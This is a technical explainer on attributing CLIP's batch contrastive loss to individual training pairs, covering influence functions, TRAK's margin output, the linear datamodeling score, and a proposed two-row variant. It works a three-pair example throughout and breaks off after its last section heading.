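# Per-example model outputs for attributing CLIP's in-batch contrastive loss

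## Background: CLIP's batch loss and what attribution methods need

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) trains a model to place images and text in a shared vector space, so that a photograph and a sentence describing it lie close together. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. People use CLIP models to classify images without task-specific training and to encode text prompts for image generators.

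Training-data attribution methods score every training example by its effect on a given output of a trained model. For CLIP, one might want to know which training images and captions led the model to match a particular photo with the words "dog on a beach". Most attribution methods assume that each training example has its own loss. CLIP's loss compares every image and caption with the others in the same training batch, so anyone applying these methods has to choose a number to represent each example.

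### The batch loss

The unit of CLIP's training data is a pair: one image with its caption. Two networks process the two halves separately. An image encoder (a ResNet or a Vision Transformer, both standard vision architectures) turns image $i$ into a vector, and a text encoder (a Transformer) turns caption $j$ into a vector of the same length. Normalising both to length one gives $u_i$ and $v_j$, whose dot product is their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. CLIP multiplies this by a learned factor, the logit scale $e^t$:

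$$S_{ij} = e^{t}\,(u_i \cdot v_j)$$

Here $t$ is a single parameter trained along with the encoders' weights. The logit scale is the inverse of what most papers call the temperature. In the original training runs, the scale started at 1/0.07, or about 14, and the developers capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. The loss depends on exponentials of $S_{ij}$, so a gap of 1 between two similarities means odds of about 2.7 to one. That gap corresponds to a cosine gap of 0.07 at a scale of 14, but only 0.01 at a scale of 100. From here on, "similarity" means $S_{ij}$ with the scale included, unless the text says cosine similarity.

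Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768 in the original runs. Comparing every image in the batch with every caption gives an $N \times N$ matrix of similarities. For image $i$, caption $i$ is the match and the other $N-1$ captions are negatives; for caption $i$, image $i$ is the match and the other images are negatives. A softmax along a row or down a column turns the similarities into matching probabilities:

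$$p_1(i) = \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}}, \qquad p_2(i) = \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ji}}}$$

So $p_1$ is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of the captions in the batch, and $p_2$ is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The loss of pair $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log p_1(i) - \log p_2(i)$$

This is the symmetric cross-entropy loss. Each half is the usual classification loss, with the captions or images in the batch as the classes. The CLIP paper likens each training step to a randomly created image dataset with 32,768 classes and one example per class.

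Sources define the loss with different constant factors. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) adds the two directions, as in the formula above. CLIP's published pseudocode averages them, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) writes the batch loss with a factor of $1/(2N)$. The constant only rescales every pair's loss equally, but loss values from two papers may differ by a factor of two because of it.

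The running example is a batch of three pairs. The numbers in the middle are similarities, with images as rows and captions as columns.

| | "dog on a beach" | "dog on grass" | "red bus" | $p_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image 1 (dog on a beach) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.721 |
| image 2 (dog on grass) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.867 |
| image 3 (red bus) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.965 |
| $p_2$ | 0.867 | 0.721 | 0.965 | |

For pair 1 the calculation runs as follows:

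$$p_1 = \frac{e^4}{e^4+e^3+e^0} = \frac{54.60}{75.68} = 0.721, \qquad p_2 = \frac{e^4}{e^4+e^2+e^0} = \frac{54.60}{62.99} = 0.867$$

$$L_1 = 0.3266 + 0.1429 \approx 0.47$$

For image 1, almost all of the probability not assigned to its own caption goes to "dog on grass" (0.265), and the bus caption gets 0.013. The two directions differ because the matrix isn't symmetric. The beach photo is closer to the grass caption than the grass photo is to the beach caption. Pair 2 has the same two probabilities in the opposite order and therefore the same loss. Pair 3 has a loss of only 0.07 because its image and caption aren't close to any of the others.

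### Influence functions

Influence functions, the oldest tool for attribution, come from robust statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning. They approximate how a prediction would differ if the model had trained without some example $z_i$, since retraining once per example is far too slow.

Suppose the trained parameters $\theta^\star$ minimise the mean loss $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i;\theta)$, and give example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The new minimum satisfies $\nabla J(\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_i;\theta) = 0$. Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives $d\theta/d\epsilon = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$, the matrix of its second derivatives. Now take any output $f$ of the model on a query $z_q$, the query being the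 pair or prediction to be explained. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{df(z_q)}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(z_q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

Removing the example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in $f$ on removal is $-1/n$ times this quantity.

The product is easier to understand from right to left. The training-loss gradient $\nabla L(z_i)$ gives the direction and strength of the example's effect on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a parameter change, which is smaller in directions where the total loss curves more steeply. For the same gradient strength, theparameters move a hundredth as far along a direction of curvature 10 as along one of curvature 0.1. Koh and Liang describe this effect as the "resistance" of the rest of the training set. The query gradient $\nabla f(z_q)$ then converts the parameter change into a change in the output.

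All of these factors matter in practice. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to separate handwritten 1s from 7s and left out parts of the formula. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 looked helpful for classifying a test 7, although many were harmful. Without the factor that reflects each training example's own loss, many examples with almost no influence got high scores.

The sign is easy to get wrong. With the minus sign, a positive value means that extra weight on $z_i$ raises $f$. Park and colleagues write the same product without the minus sign, which reverses the ranking. Using a loss as $f$, rather than a quantity that grows as the model improves, reverses it again.

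The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum. Neither holds for a deep network. Koh and Liang found a close match with actual retraining for logistic regression on ten-class digit classification, but that is about the most favorable case possible.

### TRAK's formula

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), the method of Park and colleagues, starts from that friendly case and reduces the network to it. Their central object is the model output function $f$: a single number per example whose dependence on the training data one wants to explain. For a classifier that gives probability $p$ to the correct class, they choose the log-odds, or margin:

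$$f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With this choice the cross-entropy loss $-\log p$ becomes $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is exactly the loss of a logistic regression with output $f$. The next step replaces $f$ by its first-order Taylor expansion around the trained parameters. The network is then a linear model, and the input features of example $i$ are the entries of the gradient $\nabla f(z_i)$. For logistic regression, statisticians have long had a good approximation to the effect of leaving one example out. Park and colleagues apply it, drop two terms that made little difference in their experiments, and arrive at the score for one trained model:

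$$\tau(z_q)_i = \phi(z_q)^\top\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The vectors $\phi$ are projected gradients. A full gradient has one entry per model parameter, which is far too many to store for every training example, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to reduce it to $k$ numbers. For CLIP, Park and colleagues used $k$ = 20,000. Random projections approximately preserve the inner products between gradients that the linearised model depends on.

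The matrix $\Phi$ stacks the projected gradients of all $n$ training examples as rows, and its $k \times k$ Gram matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. If thousands of training pairs push the parameters in the same dog-related direction, the Gram matrix is large along that direction, so its inverse gives each pair less weight.

The last factor, $1-p_i$, comes from the derivative of the loss $\log(1+e^{-f})$ with respect to $f$, which is $-(1-p)$. An example that the model already gets right with near certainty therefore has almost no weight. In the image-to-caption direction alone, pair 1 of the three-pair batch has weight 0.279 and the red bus has 0.035, about an eighth as much. For a different loss that is convex in $f$, the derivative of that loss with respect to $f$ plays this role.

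Since $\nabla L(z_i) = -(1-p_i)\nabla f(z_i)$, the minus signs cancel, and TRAK's score is an influence function with the Gram matrix in place of the Hessian. A positive score means that the training example raises the query's margin.

The full method averages over several models (100 for CLIP), each trained on a random subset of the data, and can then shrink small scores to zero. For CLIP, $f$ is the sum of the margins in the two matching directions.

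### The linear datamodeling score

Attribution methods often disagree about which training examples matter. Looking at the top-ranked images is a poor way to settle the disagreement, because similar-looking images need not be influential. Park and colleagues therefore proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests whether a method's scores predict what happens when the training set changes.

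To compute it, draw $m$ random subsets $D_1, \dots, D_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction of the data, and train a new model on each. Record the query's output $f$ under every new model. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and recorded outputs:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau, z_q) = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(\big\{f(z_q;\theta^\star(D_j))\big\}_{j},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in D_j}\tau(z_q)_i\big\}_{j}\Big)$$

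Suppose three training examples have scores 5, 2 and −1. Summing the scores in each subset gives a predicted value of 7 for the first and second examples, 4 for the first and third, and 1 for the second and third. The LDS depends only on order, so it is 1 for this query if retraining on the three subsets yields outputs in the same order. The overall LDS is an average over many queries.

This test takes a lot of compute because the standard protocol in TRAK trains five models on each of 100 subsets containing half the data, for a total of 500 training runs. On CIFAR-10, a small image-classification dataset, TRAK with 20 models scored 0.271 and a Koh–Liang influence function scored 0.037, though the latter used only last-layer gradients. Park and colleagues did not report an LDS for CLIP. They tested their CLIP scores by removing the highest-ranked pairs and retraining.

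An LDS also depends on both the quality of the scores and the noise of training, since two runs on the same subset give different outputs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that when $R$ runs are averaged per subset, this noise shrinks the measured Pearson correlation by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the output across training seeds divided by its variance across subsets. The paper estimates $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small network on CIFAR-10, so with five runs per subset a perfect attribution method would score about 0.77. For a BERT language model on a question-answering task, where $\lambda$ is 0.19, it would score about 0.98. The paper also finds a bias from using too few subsets. After correcting for it, 32 subsets did as well on CIFAR-10 as 96 had without the correction.

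This matters for comparing model outputs because the test itself depends on $f$. Changing $f$ changes the quantity that the scores must predict, and probably its noise. A higher LDS for one output than for another may only mean that the output varies less from run to run, or that it is closer to a sum of separate contributions. Park and colleagues point out that if $f$ is not well approximated by a linear function of which examples are present, no attribution method of this kind can score well on it. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes a related point: summing individual scores can discard joint effects, because two quite different dependences on the training set can have the same individual scores. Joint effects are probably common in CLIP, since each pair's loss depends on the other pairs in the batch.

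### Where a number per pair has to enter

The influence function contains two gradients, $\nabla f(z_q)$ and $\nabla L(z_i)$, and they place very different demands on whoever chooses the functions.

On the query side, one needs an output $f$ to explain, which can be any differentiable function of the parameters $\theta$. It could be the cosine similarity between a photo and a caption, the loss on a whole test set, or the margin of pair 1 against the grass and bus captions. The margin involves other pairs' captions, but once these negatives are fixed, it is still a function of $\theta$ with a well-defined gradient. The choice of output on the query side depends mostly on what one wants to know.

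The choice is more constrained on the training side, where attribution methods need a loss for each training pair or, for TRAK, a feature vector and a weight that together reproduce the gradient of that loss. This quantity must capture what the pair contributed to the training objective, because the formula uses it directly to predict what would happen without the pair. A poor choice here makes the prediction wrong whatever output is chosen on the query side, while a poor query-side choice means the method predicts a different quantity from the one intended.

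The output functions for the training pairs and the query can differ, although Koh and Liang use the loss for both and TRAK as published uses the gradient of $f$ for both. In TRAK's formula, the query enters only through $\phi(z_q)$, so one could use the projected gradient of a plain cosine similarity there, with the same random matrix, and leave $\Phi$ and the weights $1-p_i$ unchanged. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) also keeps its evaluation function separate from the training loss. Changing the two functions separately makes experiments easier to interpret, because if someone changes $f$ on both sides at once and the ranking of training pairs changes, it is unclear which side was responsible.

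The training side is where CLIP causes trouble. Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, spell out the assumption behind the standard derivation. It puts a weight $w_i$ in front of each example's loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, w) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,L(z_i;\theta)$$

and treats setting $w_i = 0$ as removing example $i$. That works only if $L(z_i;\theta)$ depends on $z_i$ and on no other example. CLIP's batch loss looks harmless at first sight, since it too is a sum with one term per pair. But write out the term for pair 1 in the three-pair batch:

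$$L_1 = \log\left(1 + e^{S_{12}-S_{11}} + e^{S_{13}-S_{11}}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{S_{21}-S_{11}} + e^{S_{31}-S_{11}}\right)$$

Caption 2 is in $S_{12}$ and image 2 is in $S_{21}$. Setting $w_2 = 0$ deletes $L_2$ but leaves the "dog on grass" image and caption as negatives in the loss of "dog on a beach".

With fixed batches, the total loss splits into independent terms, one per batch, and *Dissecting Representation Misalignment* writes it in that form. The standard formula would give a valid influence for a whole batch, but it would give the grass photo and the red bus the same score.

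## How one pair changes the losses of the others in its batch

Scoring the grass photo and the red bus separately requires knowing how each pair affects the losses in its batch. Each pair has its own matching loss and is also a negative in every other pair's, once through its caption and once through its image. In a batch of 32,768, that makes it a negative in 32,767 other losses. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment* points out that one can isolate a pair's own matching loss as a separate term, but that its effect as a negative is mixed with the other pairs' similarities.

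### The gradient for each similarity

Write $P_{ij}$ for the probability that image $i$'s softmax gives to caption $j$, and $Q_{ij}$ for the probability that caption $j$'s softmax gives to image $i$. The matching probabilities are the diagonal entries, $p_1(i) = P_{ii}$ and $p_2(i) = Q_{ii}$. Adding up the losses of all pairs gives the batch loss:

$$L_B = \sum_i\Big(-S_{ii} + \log\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}\Big) + \sum_j\Big(-S_{jj} + \log\sum_i e^{S_{ij}}\Big)$$

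The derivative of a log-sum-exp is a softmax probability, so

$$\frac{\partial L_B}{\partial S_{ij}} = P_{ij} + Q_{ij} - 2\delta_{ij}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. For the three-pair batch this gives:

| | "dog on a beach" | "dog on grass" | "red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| image 1 (dog on a beach) | −0.412 | 0.531 | 0.031 |
| image 2 (dog on grass) | 0.235 | −0.412 | 0.034 |
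| image 3 (red bus) | 0.034 | 0.031 | −0.071 |

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the similarities whose gradient entries are negative and lowers the rest. In this batch, the strongest effect is to lower the similarity between the beach photo and the caption "dog on grass".

Pair $n$ appears in row $n$ and column $n$, which hold $2N-1$ of the $N^2$ similarities (five of the nine here). Each off-diagonal similarity appears in the losses of two pairs. For example, $S_{12}$ is in the loss of pair 1, where caption 2 is a negative for image 1, and in the loss of pair 2, where image 1 is a negative for caption 2. Each of these two losses contributes 0.265 to the 0.531 in the table.

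Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived the one-directional version of this gradient. They note that the pull on a match equals the combined pushes on its negatives, because softmax probabilities sum to one. Their formulas use cosine similarity, which adds a factor of one over the temperature.

### Deleting a pair from the batch

Now take pair $n$ out of the batch and leave the model's parameters as they are. Its own loss $L_n$ goes. For every other image $k$, caption $n$ drops out of the softmax denominator, which shrinks by a factor of $1-P_{kn}$. The loss of image $k$ therefore falls by $-\log(1-P_{kn})$. The same happens to every other caption when image $n$ goes, and the total is exact:

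$$L_B - L_B^{(-n)} = L_n + \sum_{k\neq n}\Big[-\log(1-P_{kn}) - \log(1-Q_{nk})\Big]$$

Every term in the sum has the form $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that another pair's softmax gives to pair $n$. Deleting pair 1 removes four such terms:

| Softmax that loses a candidate | $q$ | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| grass photo, losing "dog on a beach" | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| "dog on grass", losing the beach photo | 0.265 | 0.308 |
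| bus photo, losing "dog on a beach" | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| "red bus", losing the beach photo | 0.018 | 0.018 |

They sum to 0.469. Deleting pair 1 also removes its own loss of 0.470, so the batch loss falls by 0.938 (after rounding), from 1.011 to 0.073. Half of the drop comes from pair 1's role as a negative, and 92% of that half is the reduction in pair 2's loss. Deleting the red bus pair instead would lower the batch loss by only 0.131, of which 0.059 comes from its role as a negative.

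A pair's own loss is a poor guide to how much the pair matters as a negative. If the model matched the beach photo to its caption much more strongly, with $S_{11} = 8$ instead of 4, pair 1's own loss would shrink to 0.01, but its contribution as a negative would still be exactly 0.469, because $S_{11}$ appears only in $L_1$.

Over the whole batch, though, the two roles are linked. The drops that all pairs cause as negatives, each deleted on its own, can't add up to more than the batch loss, because $\prod_n(1-q_n) \geq 1-\sum_n q_n$ for the negatives in any one softmax. The two totals are equal when each match competes with only one negative. The three-pair batch is close to that, with drops totaling 0.996 and a batch loss of 1.011. The totals differ much more in an untrained model that gives every candidate the same probability. With 32,768 pairs, each pair's own loss is $2\log N \approx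 20.8$, but deleting the pair lowers the other pairs' losses by only about 2 in total.

The same dependence is a problem for differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change a trained model. The usual method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and then adds noise. If each example's loss depends only on that example, adding one record changes the summed gradient by at most $C$. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, explain that under a contrastive loss the new record can change all $B$ existing gradients by up to $2C$ each, and also adds its own gradient, of length at most $C$. The bound is therefore $(2B+1)C$, or 65,537$C$ at CLIP's original batch size. This is the worst case, and $q$ is tiny for most pairs in a batch. To limit this dependence, Li and colleagues compare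 pairs only within small groups, so that adding or removing a pair changes the loss of one group.

### Why a change in loss is not yet an influence

The formula above holds the parameters fixed. An influence is about what happens when training responds to the deletion, and that depends on gradients. Deng and colleagues take the difference between the full loss and the loss without object $i$, and use the gradient of that difference in place of the single-example gradient. For pair $n$, the predicted change in the parameters is

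$$\Delta\theta \approx H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\big(L - L^{(-n)}\big)$$

where $L$ is the total training loss and $H$ its Hessian. With fixed batches, only the batch containing pair $n$ contributes to the difference. The gradient of one of its negative terms, for image $k$ losing caption $n$, is

$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log(1-P_{kn})\big] = P_{kn}\Big(\nabla_\theta S_{kn} - \sum_{j\neq n}\frac{P_{kj}}{1-P_{kn}}\nabla_\theta S_{kj}\Big)$$

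The bracket compares how $S_{kn}$ responds to the parameters with how the similarities of the remaining captions respond on average. A large $q$ gives the term more weight, but the term's direction depends on which features separate caption $n$ from the other candidates. *IsoCLIP* (Magistri, Goswami and colleagues) gives the corresponding gradient for an image's features, in which every caption in the batch contributes its own direction.

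Deleting a pair can change the loss a lot even when the gradient is zero. Suppose a batch consists of two photos, both captioned "dog on a beach". Each image has to choose between two identical captions, so its loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ whatever the parameters are. Deleting one pair takes the total image-to-caption loss from 1.386 to zero, a bigger drop than from any deletion in the running example. The image-to-caption gradient is zero before and after, so the deletion doesn't change what the model learns from that direction.

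The next table lists the gradient weights that belong to pair 1's own loss in the running example and those that disappear when the whole pair is removed from the batch.

| Similarity | Own loss only | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{11}$, beach photo and its caption | −0.412 | −0.412 |
| $S_{12}$, beach photo and "dog on grass" | 0.265 | 0.531 |
| $S_{21}$, grass photo and "dog on a beach" | 0.117 | 0.235 |
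| $S_{22}$, grass photo and its caption | 0 | −0.376 |

Entries that involve the bus are all below 0.04 in size. The last row is surprising because pair 1 isn't in $S_{22}$. The batch pulls the grass photo towards its own caption with weight 0.412, which would fall to 0.036 without pair 1. So more than nine tenths of that weight is there only because the batch contains a similar pair. An attribution based on pair 1's own loss doesn't capture any of this effect.

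### Reweighting, deletion and replacement

At least three different interventions go by the name of a pair's influence, and they ask different questions about training.

*Reweighting* changes the weight on the pair's own loss, as the standard influence function does. At a weight of zero the pair is still a negative for all the others, so training pushes the beach photo away from captions but never matches it with one. The resulting score doesn't predict what would happen without the pair, but it may still be useful to someone who wants to know what the model learned from matching this image with this caption.

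*Deletion* removes the pair from both roles and leaves a batch of $N-1$. Deng and colleagues define it with a vector of zeros and ones that marks which objects are present in training, so the loss can depend on the absent object in any way. Deletion makes every remaining matching problem easier because each has one fewer candidate. The effect is substantial in a batch of three (random guessing gives a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ per direction with three candidates and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ with two), but very small with tens of thousands of pairs.

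*Replacement* puts another pair in the deleted pair's place. This is closer to what happens when someone removes a pair from the dataset and retrains, as Park and colleagues did to test their CLIP scores, since training normally fills its batches. The net drop in the batch loss is then the drop from deleting the old pair minus whatever the new pair adds. If the new pair has similarity 4 with its own match and 0 with everything else, the batch loss is 0.216, compared with 0.073 after deletion alone, and the weight on $S_{22}$ is −0.071, compared with −0.036. If the new pair is another dog on a beach with the same similarities as the old one, nothing changes. Replacement therefore has no single value until one specifies how to draw the new pair. Real training also reshuffles its batches every epoch, which changes the other pairs as well.

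### Hard negatives and false negatives

For a pair like the red bus, which has little in common with the rest of its batch, every $q$ is close to zero, so deletion and reweighting give nearly the same result. The results differ for hard negatives, wrong candidates that the model scores as almost as similar as the match.

The softmax concentrates the push on these cases, and the logit scale controls how strongly. For the beach photo, the grass caption receives 95% of the total push on negatives. Halving the logit scale would lower that share to 82%, and doubling it would raise it above 99%. Wang and Liu tested how much this concentration matters, using models that match two altered versions of the same image rather than images and captions. Models trained with a simple loss that pushed all negatives away equally did considerably worse on later tasks. When that loss was applied only to the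 nearest negatives, results were competitive with those of the ordinary contrastive loss. This is decent evidence that a small number of negatives accounts for most of the loss's benefit, at least for image-only models.

Similar captions don't always make hard negatives. In *Which Negatives Matter?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied datasets with long, detailed captions, in which a caption and the one most similar to it had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.94 under the text encoder. When they fine-tuned an already strong CLIP-style model in batches of 128, the loss still fell below 0.001 on 80% of the batches they measured in the first epoch. Over all ten epochs, the gradient was numerically zero in 47% of measurements. In such a batch, no pair has appreciable influence under reweighting or deletion. Captions this similar can coexist with such low losses probably because a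 random batch of 128 seldom contains a caption's closest match, and because $q$ depends on how well an image fits a caption, which the similarity between captions reflects only roughly. Someone looking for influential negatives should therefore compute $q$ itself.

False negatives are candidates that the loss counts as wrong although they fit, such as a second caption that also describes the photo. Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* that false negatives distort the embeddings and harm retrieval, which depends on ranking similar candidates correctly, and that the problem grows as a model gets better at recognising meaning. They propose a loss that limits how hard training pushes such candidates away. The contrastive loss alone cannot be used to identify false negatives. Wang and Liu give an example where swapping the embeddings of two images leaves this loss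 unchanged, although only one of the arrangements puts related images next to each other.

In the batch with two photos captioned "dog on a beach", the influence attributed to pair 1 depends on whether the pair is deleted or its loss is reweighted to zero. In the caption-to-image direction, let $p$ be the probability that the shared caption gives to photo 1. The first pair's loss is $-\log p$ and the second's is $-\log(1-p)$, so together they push the photos towards equal similarity with the caption, at $p = 0.5$. Deleting pair 1 leaves the remaining photo with no negatives. Reweighting pair 1 to zero leaves $-\log(1-p)$ in place, so training pushes photo 1 away from a caption that describes it accurately. If the query is the similarity between photo 1 and that caption, reweighting will probably credit pair 1 with a large positive influence, but much of that influence cancels a push that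 exists only because photo 1 is still in the batch as a negative.

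## TRAK's output for CLIP: the sum of two matching margins

Park and colleagues deal with CLIP's batch by looking at one pair's own loss, $L_i = -\log p_1 - \log p_2$, and leaving out what the pair does as a negative for others. Their scores therefore answer the reweighting question, not the deletion one. Since each half of this loss is an ordinary classification loss, they compute TRAK's usual output for classifiers, the margin, in each direction and add the two:

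$$f = f_1 + f_2, \qquad f_1 = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = S_{ii} - \log\sum_{j\neq i} e^{S_{ij}}, \qquad f_2 = \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = S_{ii} - \log\sum_{j\neq i} e^{S_{ji}}$$

For pair 1 of the three-pair batch, $f_1 = 4 - \log(e^3+e^0) = 0.951$ and $f_2 = 4 - \log(e^2+e^0) = 1.873$, so $f = f_1 + f_2 = 2.824$. The model's odds are 2.6 to one for the right caption and 6.5 to one for the right image, and $f$ is the logarithm of their product. All of these numbers depend on the negatives, which are chosen separately.

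Park and colleagues write $S_{ij}$ as a plain cosine similarity, with no logit scale, so an implementation has to multiply it by the trained scale. Without the scale, $p_1$ could not exceed about 0.012 in the batches of 600 they used to train their CLIP models, even if the match had cosine 1 and all 599 negatives had cosine −1.

### Why margins

TRAK's leave-one-out formula comes from logistic regression with two classes. Park and colleagues extend it to more classes by using the label. They always know the correct class, even for a query, so they can group all the others together as "wrong". This avoids splitting a problem with $c$ classes into $c^2$ two-class problems, which would mean a million problems for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and more than a billion for a CLIP batch of 32,768. With this grouping, the margin turns the cross-entropy loss into a logistic-regression loss, $\log(1+e^{-f})$,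 with every label equal to 1. In CLIP, the match takes the place of the correct class.

TRAK can use any output $f$ in which the training loss is convex, not only the margin. Choosing among such outputs mostly means deciding how much of the calculation to replace with a linear approximation. Park and colleagues advise linearising as much of the model's output as possible, but not too much. If one linearises nothing, the Newton step must account for all the curvature in the network, which is essentially what a Hessian-based influence function does. Taking the loss itself as $f$ linearises too much, because the loss curves sharply.

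For the beach photo, a linear approximation of $\log p_1$ can predict a probability above 1. Suppose a parameter change lowers the photo's similarity to "dog on grass" from 3 to 1 and leaves the other similarities unchanged. The true $p_1$ rises from 0.721 to 0.936. A linear approximation of the margin predicts 0.946, while a linear approximation of $\log p_1$ predicts 1.23.

Park and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical and empirical work in which a classifier's margin was close to a linear function of which training examples were present. It isn't obvious that this carries over to CLIP, where each caption is its own class and the classes change with every batch. Some of the earlier work also used a simpler margin, the correct class's score minus the highest wrong class's score. For pair 1, this would give 1 and 2 instead of 0.951 and 1.873, but the gap grows with the number of negatives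 that score close to the highest one. With 599 equally similar negatives, the simpler margin is higher by $\log 599 \approx 6.4$.

### The sum does not determine the loss

Each margin fits logistic regression exactly in its own direction. Park and colleagues conclude that their sum does too, and that they can apply the same formula as before. This step fails. The pair's loss is

$$L_i = \log(1+e^{-f_1}) + \log(1+e^{-f_2})$$

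and one can't compute it from $f_1+f_2$ alone. All the rows below have the same sum:

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_1+f_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.412 | 1.412 | 2.824 | 0.436 |
| 0.951 | 1.873 | 2.824 | 0.470 |
| 0 | 2.824 | 2.824 | 0.751 |
| −2 | 4.824 | 2.824 | 2.135 |

Pair 1 is the second row. In the last row, the model gives the right caption a probability of only 0.12, but the sum is no lower because the margin in the other direction is large enough to offset this. For a given sum, the loss is always smallest when the two margins are equal, since $\log(1+e^{-f})$ is convex.

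TRAK's weighting is hard to apply to CLIP because the algorithm weights each training example by $1-p$, where $p$ is its correct-class probability, and a CLIP pair has two such probabilities. Treating $f$ as the output of a logistic regression, as the paper's wording suggests, gives pair 1 the weight $1/(1+e^{f}) = 0.056$, but the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two margins have sizes 0.279 and 0.133. This weight is too small even when the two probabilities are equal. With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.9$, it is 0.012, while both derivatives have size 0.1.

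Averaging the two probabilities' complements gives a more sensible single weight, $\bar w = 1 - \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}$, or 0.206 for pair 1. What this still misses has a simple form:

$$-\nabla L_i = (1-p_1)\nabla f_1 + (1-p_2)\nabla f_2 = \bar w\,(\nabla f_1+\nabla f_2) + \frac{p_2-p_1}{2}\,(\nabla f_1-\nabla f_2)$$

The last term vanishes if the two directions have the same probability or the same gradient. The match's similarity cancels out of $\nabla f_1 - \nabla f_2$, so the error is entirely about the negatives. For pair 1, the main coefficients are:

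| Similarity | Pull from the actual loss | Summed margins, weight 0.206 |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{11}$, beach photo and its caption | 0.412 | 0.412 |
| $S_{12}$, beach photo and "dog on grass" | −0.265 | −0.196 |
| $S_{21}$, grass photo and "dog on a beach" | −0.117 | −0.181 |

Training pushes the beach photo away from the grass caption more than twice as hard as it pushes the grass photo away from the beach caption. With summed margins, the two pushes look almost equal. The effect is probably largest for pairs with vague captions. A photo captioned "a dog" may be easy to match to its caption if the other captions describe different scenes, even though the caption fits dozens of photos.

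### Two rows per pair

The natural fix is to treat each pair as two training examples, one per direction. The version below is a new, unpublished derivation from TRAK's formula and still needs testing.

Linearise $f_1$ and $f_2$ separately. Write $g_{i,d} = \nabla f_d(z_i)$ for the gradient of pair $i$'s margin in direction $d$, and $b_{i,d}$ for the constant left over from the Taylor expansion. The linearised training objective is

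$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{d=1}^{2}\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-g_{i,d}^\top\theta - b_{i,d}\big)\Big)$$

This is a true logistic regression with $2n$ examples, all with label 1. Dropping the pair's own loss means dropping two rows at once. Let $X_i$ be the matrix with those two gradients as rows, $q_i = (1-p_1,\,1-p_2)^\top$, $R_i$ the diagonal matrix with entries $p_1(1-p_1)$ and $p_2(1-p_2)$, and $A = \sum_i X_i^\top R_i X_i$. One Newton step from the trained parameters then gives

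$$\theta^\star - \theta^\star_{-i} \approx A^{-1}X_i^\top\big(I - R_iX_iA^{-1}X_i^\top\big)^{-1}q_i$$

In the one-row case, the matrix in brackets is the scalar denominator that Park and colleagues drop from their estimator. Dropping its $2\times 2$ counterpart, dropping the curvature weights $R$ as they do, and projecting the gradients leads to

$$\tau(z_q)_i = \phi(z_q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Big[(1-p_1)\,\phi_{i,1} + (1-p_2)\,\phi_{i,2}\Big]$$

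where $\Phi$ now has $2n$ rows. For pair 1 the weights are 0.279 and 0.133, so the training side reproduces the gradient of the pair's own loss exactly. On the query side one can still use the sum of margins, or either margin alone.

The extra computation and storage are moderate. Each training pair needs two gradients instead of one, but the Gram matrix stays $k \times k$, and after adding both rows to it, one only has to store the bracket. It is less clear whether dropping the terms is as harmless for CLIP as it was for the classifiers that Park and colleagues tested. They suggest that restoring them may help outside classification.

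It's also possible to keep one row per pair with a different number. The loss is $-\log(p_1p_2)$, so the log-odds of the product does satisfy the logistic-regression identity:

$$f^\ast = \log\frac{p_1p_2}{1-p_1p_2} = -\log\big(e^{-f_1}+e^{-f_2}+e^{-f_1-f_2}\big)$$

When both margins are large, $f^\ast$ is close to the smaller of the two, so a good score in one direction can't make up for a bad one in the other. For pair 1 it equals 0.512, with a weight of 0.375. But linearising $f^\ast$ fixes the balance between the directions at its current value, while using two rows lets it shift as the parameters change. The two-row version is therefore the safer approximation, although $f^\ast$ would be easier to add to existing code.

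### The expanded formula gives a different output

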